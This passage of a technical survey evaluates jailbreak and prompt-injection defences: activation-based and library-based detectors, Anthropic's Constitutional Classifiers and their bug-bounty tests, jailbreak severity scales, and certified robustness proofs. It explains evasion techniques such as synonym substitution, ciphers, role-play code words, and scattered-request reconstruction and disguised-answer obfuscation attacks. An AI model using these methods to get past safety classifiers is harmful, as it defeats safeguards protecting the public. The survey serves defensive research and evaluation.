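Injection detectors can also flag harmless text, because people write legitimately about prompt injection. NotInject tests for this with 339 harmless texts that contain the vocabulary of attacks. Munirathinam, an independent developer, added a component to his own open-source detector and tested it on two sets of harmless texts. The component caused no extra false alarms on a set of 56 texts, but it raised the false-positive rate on NotInject from 0.9% to 3.8%. He also argues that reported false-positive rates below 1% usually result from test data that closely resemble the classifier's training data.

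### Newer claims of robustness

Two detectors from 2026, MTK and GuardrailAgent, are claimed to withstand adaptive attacks, but the tests behind these claims differ a good deal from the search that broke the commercial detectors.

MTK starts with 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer of the protected model, it ranks all 1,600 by how close their activations are to those of a new prompt, then records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. An ordinary prompt should be close to harmless prompts at every layer. A jailbreak tends to start near the malicious prompts and drift towards the harmless ones in later layers, as its disguise takes effect. An anomaly detector, trained only on harmless prompts, flags unusual sequences of ranks. MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks, but it does need the model's activations, so an operator cannot use it to screen prompts for a model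 that someone else runs.

The MTK paper gave its attacker full access to the model and the detector. The attacker used GCG with an added penalty for being detected, which reduced the detection rates of four earlier detectors to between 0% and 28%. MTK still caught 76% of attacks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. The paper calculates the attacker's overall success rate as 17% on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna by multiplying the share of attacks that jailbreak the model by the share that MTK misses. This assumes that missed attacks are as likely to jailbreak the model as caught ones.

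This was a serious test, but it has a weakness also seen in tests of image defences. Ranking has no useful gradient, so the attack optimised substitute losses based on distance. If a substitute is a poor guide, the attack fails even when good adversarial prompts exist, as in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the randomised detector. A search like Nasr and colleagues' needs no gradient and could use MTK's anomaly score directly. The paper's tests included neither such a search nor human attackers.

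The 85% average detection rate that the paper reports for Llama 2 also somewhat overstates MTK's benefit. The average covers 27 versions of the attack, including six in which no prompt jailbroke the model. MTK detected every prompt in those six versions, which raised the average without preventing any harm. The low false-positive rate on sensitive prompts also calls for caution, because the paper says its reference and test prompts come from different datasets but lists OR-Bench and AdvBench as sources for both.

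GuardrailAgent compares each prompt with a library of about 2,400 known jailbreaks. If it finds no close match, a language model checks the prompt against summaries of 30 research papers on attack methods. A second agent compares the protected model's answer with about 900 known harmful responses. If it flags the answer to a prompt that the first agent missed, the system adds that prompt to the library. When the library started empty, this feedback alone raised the detection rate for prompts from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attacks.

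With a full library, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of jailbreaks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. GuardrailAgent's false-positive rate was 1.6%. Some of these false positives arose because public jailbreak collections also contain ordinary prompts. For example, it flagged a request for a one-day tour of Rome because the request resembled a travel-planning prompt in one such collection. Screening a prompt takes 6.8 seconds and costs about $0.006.

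The high detection rate is weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar attacks, because the library contains prompts made with GCG and PAIR, two of the test attacks. The 30 summaries also cover the papers that introduced GCG, PAIR and three of the other test attacks or close relatives of them. Chang and colleagues' first adaptive test added five standard injection texts to the end of jailbreak prompts. None of them reliably manipulated the agent's decision, but one lowered the detection rate for prompts from 93.1% to 85.9%, which roughly doubled the share of missed attacks.

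Their second test replaced words with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until a prompt no longer resembled anything in the library. Of 1,440 prompts, 232 got past the library, 48 got past the whole input stage, and 20 (1.4%) jailbroke the model. The unaltered prompts had succeeded more often, at 4.9%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rewording damaged the jailbreaks. But an attacker who knows that the original works can send the original, so an adaptive attack that does worse than a static one is too weak to measure robustness. This attack tried to evade only the first of three checks and received no feedback from the other two.

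The table compares the adaptive tests:

| Test | What the attacker had | Method and budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, ten image detectors | All parameters | Gradient search with a loss suited to each detector | All ten evaded |
| Nasr and colleagues, four prompt detectors | Score and alarm | Search by a language model, up to 800 queries | 71% to 94% success on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
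| MTK | All parameters | Gradient search with substitute losses, 1,000 rounds on Llama 2 | 13% and 17% success on two models |
| GuardrailAgent | Similarity to the library | Synonym swaps, up to 20 rounds | 1.4% success |

The attack success rates fall as the tests get weaker or less suited to the detector, so they can't be taken as proof that the newer detectors are more robust. MTK's result is the more informative of the two because the same kind of attack defeated its predecessors.

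In a small but proper test, Munirathinam attacked one of his own detectors, which compares incoming text with known attacks and matches them even when words are replaced with listed synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none when the attacker could see the synonym list.

### What attackers outside the laboratory can see

Nasr and colleagues deliberately asked whether a defence can be broken, and left open how hard it would be for a real attacker. Their search had access to the classifier's confidence score and to whether it had flagged the prompt. A chatbot's user normally sees only an answer or a refusal, and someone who plants an injection on a web page may never see the agent that reads it.

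The lack of a score is a smaller obstacle than it appears. Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are publicly available, so an attacker can run a copy, read its scores and query it without limit. Model Armor is proprietary, but an attacker can test attacks on a substitute detector and hope they transfer, as image attacks usually did. The people in the competition received no scores, but they saw the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which a commercial service might hide.

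A limit on queries would have to be strict. The successful searches against the four detectors on Gemini 2.5 Pro typically needed 21 to 46 queries, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. A limit that strict could also block ordinary users, who can easily send 50 messages in a day. Reacting to suspicious attempts may work better. Munirathinam implemented a tracker that becomes stricter towards a source after repeated near misses. In his test, ten prompts just below the alarm threshold made the system block a later, less suspicious one from the same source. Nobody has shown how well this works against an attacker who has several accounts or rehearses on a private copy.

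Attackers with less information seem to succeed less often. PIGuard let through 28% of attacks in the AutoDojo tests, where the attacker saw only how often each injection worked, compared with 71% in the tests that gave the attacker scores and 800 queries. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the attacker's access explains only part of the gap. A 28% rate is still high for an agent that can send email or move money.

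Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. For agents, another option is to limit what an attack can achieve once it gets through. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that enforce fixed rules on the agent's actions from outside the model. Nasr and colleagues left one such system, CaMeL, out of their tests. It plans the agent's actions before reading any untrusted data, so most of the attacks they chose could not have succeeded against it. But many useful tasks, such as following the instructions in an email, cannot be planned before the agent has read the data.

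## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The prompt detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke are designed to recognise attacks on any topic. The Constitutional Classifiers built by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are narrower. These safety classifiers block text about making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and are meant to let everything else through.

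The company also concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, define these as prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draw out detailed, specific harmful information. They worry mainly about a person without expertise, who would need correct answers to many different questions and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. That person would gain little from a jailbreak that works on one question in ten, but one that works on nearly all of them would in effect give them a model with no safeguards.

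### From a written list to training data

The "constitution" is two plain-language lists, one of disallowed content and one of allowed content. In the version for chemical weapons, the disallowed list covers obtaining, producing and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting around the controls on their sale. The allowed list is much longer and includes school chemistry, cooking and cleaning products. It also includes phishing scams and fake IDs, because they fall outside this classifier's subject and the model's own safety training has to handle them.

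A language model trained without safety refusals writes prompts for the entries on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers then create variants of these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several changes. They also have a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. To limit false alarms, they add ordinary prompts that outside contractors collected. If a new danger appears, the developers can edit the lists and generate new data without waiting for real cases of misuse.

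### What each classifier catches

The output classifier reads only the model's answer, which makes it useful against disguised prompts and GCG strings but weak against encoded answers. So besides harmful requests, the input classifier looks for prompts that try to set up a code or ask for an answer that nobody could understand without seeing the prompt.

Chatbots display an answer while they are still generating it, so the output classifier must assess the answer before it is complete. After every token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once this probability passes a threshold.

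Each training answer has a single label y, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

L = λ · L_NTP + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ), summed from t = 1 to T,

where pₜ is the prediction after t tokens. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, grows as the prediction moves away from the label. L_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets how much it counts.

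At the start of training, pₜ is simply the classifier's current score sₜ. Sharma and colleagues then shift gradually to the highest score so far:

pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ),

with ω rising from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. They do this because the system cannot take back a decision to stop. If a harmless answer scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 on successive tokens and the threshold is 0.6, the user loses the answer at the second token, however low the later scores are. Training on the maximum penalises that spike for the rest of the answer. Using the maximum from the beginning can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects the gradient.

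### The research prototype

Anthropic built the prototype's two classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. It invited 405 people to attack the system over two months, and 183 were active, defined as sending at least 15 queries and triggering at least three blocks. Anthropic gave participants ten CBRN questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got all ten answered. Participants knew the system's design but not its parameters. For most of the programme, they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

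Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Their headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is based on the lower end of that interval.

A language model graded the answers against key points taken from an unguarded model's answers to the same questions. An answer passed if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's average score. None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, and nine passed more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's full level of detail, no report passed more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. One report appeared to pass all ten, but a bug had let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the response.

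The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so its resistance to attack is weak evidence of how well a usable system would hold up. The best-scoring attacks mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly innocent or by producing very long answers that happened to include enough key points. Sharma and colleagues infer that the grader was easier to beat than the classifiers. This also means that some of the 4,720 hours went into beating the grader.

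To measure each classifier's contribution, the researchers replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts. Prompts passed the half-detail standard 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on ordinary Claude. The rate fell to 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers.

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He thought that an attack on some of the questions would already show a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues offer a rough model that helps to explain their choice. Suppose that a process has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and that an unguarded model gives its user a 95% chance at each step. Based on their best participant, they assume that an attacker on the guarded system has a 60% chance of a full answer and otherwise gets a partial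 one, which gives a 50% chance of success. The chance per step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

Over 50 steps, a user of the unguarded model succeeds 7.7% of the time, while the attacker succeeds about 0.0002% of the time, or about 36,000 times less often. The paper's own simulation gives a reduction of about 100,000-fold.

The model assumes that steps are independent and that nobody can recover from a failure. Sharma and colleagues concede that a real person could ask again. An expert stuck on one step needs only one answer, so Willison's objection is stronger for skilled attackers than for the novices the defence is mainly meant to stop.

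### The cheaper version

To make the system more practical, Anthropic built the classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and limited them to chemical weapons. These classifiers guarded a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic also lengthened the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and added more kinds of augmentation.

They tested this version automatically, without human attackers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post published with the paper, reports that 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. An attack succeeded if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answers, including two harmful ones. This standard is easier for an attacker to meet than the half-detail standard used for the prototype. But the test was largely static,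 since the prompts did not change in response to being blocked. Sharma and colleagues also used their jailbreak dataset to choose the thresholds, which may make the 4.4% slightly optimistic.

Stopping an answer partway through is only useful if the harmful part has not yet appeared. To test this, Sharma and colleagues cut off blocked answers at the token where the output classifier would have stopped them. Out of about 10,000 attempts, 117 of the shortened answers (1.17%) still contained harmful information.

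On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues estimated that computing cost rose by 23.7%, based on Anthropic's prices and the average length of prompts and answers. They assumed that the classifier checks each complete answer once.

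### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, all of whom got past the first question, and estimated that they spent a total of 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. On 5 February it added prizes of $10,000 and $20,000.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of the final answer and adapt the method to several questions. The successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and harmless code words for dangerous substances. The automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, but Anthropic found that regrading would have changed only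 0.26% of the results.

The test favoured the attackers in two ways. They learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live service it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered alarms and patched the weaknesses they found. Even so, the result showed that the prototype's clean record did not extend to every system built on the same method.

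### Why separate checks miss some attacks

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the original design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, such as a long computer program, and asks the model to assemble and answer it. No single piece triggers the input classifier. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that it looks like cooking advice to the output classifier.

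The 2025 system scores the prompt and the answer separately and blocks the exchange if either score is too high. If the prompt defines a code and the answer uses it, each can look acceptable while the pair is harmful. Lowering both thresholds would catch more of these pairs, but it would also block many harmless programs and recipes.

The exchange classifier instead computes D(x, y). It classifies the prompt alone first, then repeatedly classifies the prompt and answer together as the model generates the answer. This also helps against reconstruction, because the model often reassembles the hidden request recognisably at the start of its answer. A classifier built from a small model may still fail to decode text that the larger model can. Theorists have studied this problem in general terms.

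Disguises also hurt the attacker by making the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that a more careful attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

### How the exchange classifier compared

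Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four successive designs, using eight CBRN questions. They called an attack high-risk if, for more than five of the eight questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | High-risk attacks | Queries | Attacks per million queries | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
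| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers were universal, meaning they got all eight questions answered at the half-detail standard. Their inventors reported spending 27 hours on average. One universal attack worked against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

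These counts are so small that chance could explain much of the difference. If the first two designs had been equally easy to break, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still have occurred about one time in four. The designs also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. For the last two designs, they raised the top prize to $35,000, replaced four of the questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. Those changes probably made the later tests harder for the defence, which counts in its favour.

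### Cheaper screening

The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the two separate ones. To reduce the computation, Cunningham and colleagues added a smaller classifier that checked every exchange first and sent about 10% of them to the full classifier. A false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation, so the first stage can flag exchanges much more readily than a classifier that refuses requests by itself.

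The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one. Average compute was therefore about 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 of that needed to run the large one on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of this average, so further savings had to come mainly from there.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which takes the protected model's own internal activations ψ at each token and computes

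p = σ(W · ψ + b).

W and b are learned weights, and σ turns the result into a probability. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations to write its answer. On a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, the probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

In training, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm. They also give the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. Each exchange has only one label, so without this weighting the probe would learn to score harmless openings as harmful because harmful content sometimes follows them.

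The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For these, the system combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The combination did better than either part alone because their mistakes are less alike than those of two ordinary classifiers.

In its post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic argues that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. The image detector by Metzen and colleagues also used internal activations, but attackers with full access evaded it completely. Claude's users do not have its parameters, so the argument is more plausible for Claude than for an open model.

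Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. In December 2025 the system ran on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and flagged 0.05% of it. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but that figure came from about 19 conversations and a different constitution. Cunningham and colleagues measured all four designs on live traffic, and the table shows a smaller drop, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The saving in computation is far larger and much better established than the reduction in refusals.

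A rate of 0.05% is still very low for a detector. Out of a million inputs, it would flag 500. If 100 of the million were malicious, as in the earlier example, at most one flag in five could be correct, which is a great improvement on one in 590. But the rate is an average over all users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so biologists and chemists are probably refused more often than average.

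### What hours to break measure

A success rate applies to a particular set of prompts and can be low even when one of them works every time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a late-2026 outside comparison of AI models, estimates that a single attempt gets past the chemical-weapons safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 50 of them would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

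Defenders want to know how much effort an attack requires, and the time needed to find a working one measures this more closely. A defence that takes 100 hours to break will deter more people than one that takes 27, and it gives the operator more time to notice repeated alarms.

The measure is easy to misread, however, because the 100 hours come from one person's report of one attack, and an average over successful attacks leaves out everyone who tried and failed. In the test of the final system, participants spent a total of 1,736 hours and found one high-risk attack, which took its inventor 30 hours. The total is a better guide to how rare such attacks are, and the 30 hours to how quickly a talented attacker may find one. No participant found a universal jailbreak, but if such discoveries occur at random, this result is still compatible with one about every 580 hours.

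Much also depends on the attacker. No one in the two-stage design's bounty programme matched an unguarded model's detail on all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Better tools reduce the human hours an attack takes, so a figure from January 2026 may already be too high, and an attacker who follows a published working method needs only minutes.

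Anthropic also chose the questions, set the pass mark and ran the grader. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the non-profit FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but their comparison of the four designs is based on Anthropic's own programme.

### Outside tests and harder subjects

FAR.AI has since measured the cost of finding a universal attack, which it defined as one that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), its July press release, describes testing each of four models against 1,500 attacks built by combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Finding a universal attack cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6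 Sol after spending more than $14,200 on each.

This is useful independent evidence that Anthropic's safeguards stop known methods and recombinations of them. The test covers the whole product, including the model's own refusals, so it does not show how much the classifiers contribute. It also does not cover attackers who invent new techniques, and FAR.AI describes the standard it published alongside the results as a floor.

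The low refusal rates also depend on the subject. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent, but security professionals search for software flaws every day. Anthropic also uses safety classifiers for cyberattacks on Claude Fable 5's traffic. It deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as a "safety margin", which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

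### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

The US government and Anthropic disagreed sharply about whether a jailbreak of Fable 5 mattered. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Amazon got past the model's cyber safeguards by presenting a security exercise as a request to fix code. The government responded with export restrictions, and the model was unavailable for three weeks. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, and less capable models could find the same flaws.

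In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for such cases, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. If the first score is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the others. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but rates zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

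The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Severity and likelihood combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how much the other scores can change the rating.

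Such a scale credits partial jailbreaks, as Willison wanted. A technique earns the top score for scope if it works on two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without being redesigned, so it doesn't have to succeed on every question in a set. Discovery scores zero if it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special equipment, and three if anyone can look the method up. An attack that took 100 hours to find would start with a low discovery score and rise to three once somebody posted it online.

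The framework covers only cyberattacks, so it cannot yet be used to rate the CBRN jailbreaks in Anthropic's two papers. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it in the meantime.

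## What has been proved about smoothing, detection and filtering

Many of the defences described so far looked strong until somebody found a better attack. A proof can rule out every attack, but only under its assumptions. Researchers have proved a useful guarantee for images with a method called randomised smoothing. Most of the theorems about detectors and text filters instead establish limits on what a defence can achieve.

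### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which SmoothLLM adapted for prompts, makes many noisy copies of an image, classifies each one and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

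Here ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every pixel value. Let pA be the probability of the most common class and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose that σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. An attacker with that budget could change 1,000 pixel values by about five brightness levels out of 255 each.

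The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by δ too. When δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so f cannot treat them very differently. The worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the wrong class on the side the cloud is moving towards. Even then, the right class keeps a share of

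Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, an attack of size 0.5 lowers this share from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. The share falls to 50% only when the attack reaches size 0.64.

This argument holds against an adaptive attacker because it covers every δ shorter than R, however the attacker found it. It holds even if the attacker knows f and σ and averages over the noise, as in expectation over transformation. Random resizing and BaRT also relied on randomness, but only to make adversarial examples harder to find. With smoothing, no adversarial example exists within the radius, so a better search doesn't help.

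Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on pA. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The number of copies also caps the radius R, which is just under 4σ even if the network assigns all 100,000 to the same class. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100, it took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close.

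### Adding a denoiser

The radius is large only if f recognises images under heavy noise, which ordinary classifiers do badly. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) keeps an existing classifier and puts a denoiser D in front of it. The system adds noise, removes it with D, classifies the result and takes the vote. The theorem still holds because it applies to any function, including f(D(x)). A poor denoiser makes the radius smaller but cannot make the certificate false.

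D's task is easier than purification because D only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added, whereas a purifier has to remove a perturbation designed to survive it. Salman and colleagues also trained D to preserve the label that the classifier gives the clean image, because a denoiser can restore an image well by the usual measure and still lose information that the classifier uses.

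Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, the denoiser D raised certified accuracy from 4% to 33%. It raised it to 31% when the defender could only query the classifier and had to train D on substitute classifiers. Salman and colleagues used this query-only version on commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

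Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a public diffusion model as the denoiser. They matched its noise level to σ and had it estimate the clean image in a single step. DiffPure takes many steps and comes with no such certificate. One step was much faster and also gave better accuracy, probably because each further step adds fresh noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, a 2025 paper on a many-step version, likewise notes that extra steps increase the variance. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet by L2 radius:

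| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, classifier trained on noise (2019) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Trained denoiser, ordinary classifier (2020) | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Best classifiers trained for smoothing (to 2022) | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary classifier (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

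Some of the gain at small radii probably comes from the classifier, which is much larger than ResNet-50 and scores 88.6% on clean images. The method also used extra training data, which most competing methods did not. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies per second, so a certificate based on 100,000 copies took about two minutes.

### Certified results since then

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, combined diffusion denoising with classifiers trained for smoothing and reached 53.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports the best certified accuracy among the methods it compares, but its 32.7% at the same radius is below both the DiffSmooth result and the 2022 diffusion result.

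Recent papers have made clearer progress on speed. The method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) outperforms competing methods on ImageNet except those that use diffusion models, and runs 9 to 12 times faster than those. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an analytical approximation, which makes certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) extends certificates from labelling images to matching them with text.

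Another line of work certifies robustness without noise or random sampling, so the guarantee involves no element of chance. If a network's output f(x) can change by at most K times the change in its input, and the sign of f(x) decides between two classes, then no perturbation smaller than |f(x)|/K can change the label. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at a radius of 1 over earlier networks of this kind. But the developer has to build and train the network for this purpose, so an operator cannot add the protection to an existing model.

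### What the certificate leaves out

An L2 radius of 0.5 is small compared with the changes allowed in the earlier ImageNet tests, which often let an attacker change every pixel value by 4/255. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so such a change can reach an L2 size of 6.1. If an attacker can change every value, a radius of 0.5 guarantees protection only against changes of up to about a third of one brightness level per value. On CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, the same radius covers changes of about 2.3/255 per value. The 71.1% in the table is therefore not comparable with the accuracies measured under L-infinity attacks on DiffPure.

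Cohen and colleagues show that for any perturbation larger than R, some classifier with the same pA and pB would change its answer. Proving a larger radius would therefore require information about f beyond pA and pB.

The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, so g can still be confidently and robustly wrong. An attacker inside the radius can effectively deny service by pushing the vote so close to an even split that the system abstains on most attempts.

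The radius has no direct counterpart for prompts, and erase-and-check limits the number of added tokens instead.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Feature squeezing and the other image detectors rely on the hope that detecting an attack is easier than classifying the attacked image correctly. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that this advantage is limited.

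A detector is robust at distance ε if it labels the clean image x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either rejects it or still labels it correctly. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never rejects. Suppose the incoming image x̂ is at most ε/2 from x. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for an image x′ that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for x′.

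The search has to succeed, because the original x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The image it finds may be a different one, but its distance from x is at most

ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector is robust over that distance, so its label for x′ must be right. Coding theorists use the same argument to show that a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

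The resulting classifier is far too slow to use because it may have to search an enormous number of images, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited by a shortage of data rather than computing power, so a very robust classifier would be surprising even if it were slow. He has evidence for this but no proof.

Reviewers can use the reduction to check quickly whether a detection result is plausible. A CIFAR-10 detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would imply a slow classifier with 90% at 4/255, but the best real classifier at the time reached about 79%. To convert published detection results into robust accuracy, Tramèr subtracts the false-positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error from 100%. For one detector these were at most 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves at least 56% at an L2 distance of 4. This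 would imply a slow classifier with at least 56% at a distance of 2, where the best classifier he knew of scored 10%.

Tramèr checked 14 detectors and found that the reported results for 12 of them implied a more robust classifier than any then known. One of the 12 was feature squeezing, whose ImageNet results implied robust accuracy of at least 67% at an L2 distance of 0.5, compared with 54% for the best classifier. The check shows that nobody should have expected these results to hold against an adaptive attacker. It doesn't show that Xu and colleagues measured them wrongly, because they tested against static attackers. Yu and colleagues did use adaptive attacks, and their results implied a much more believable 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier.

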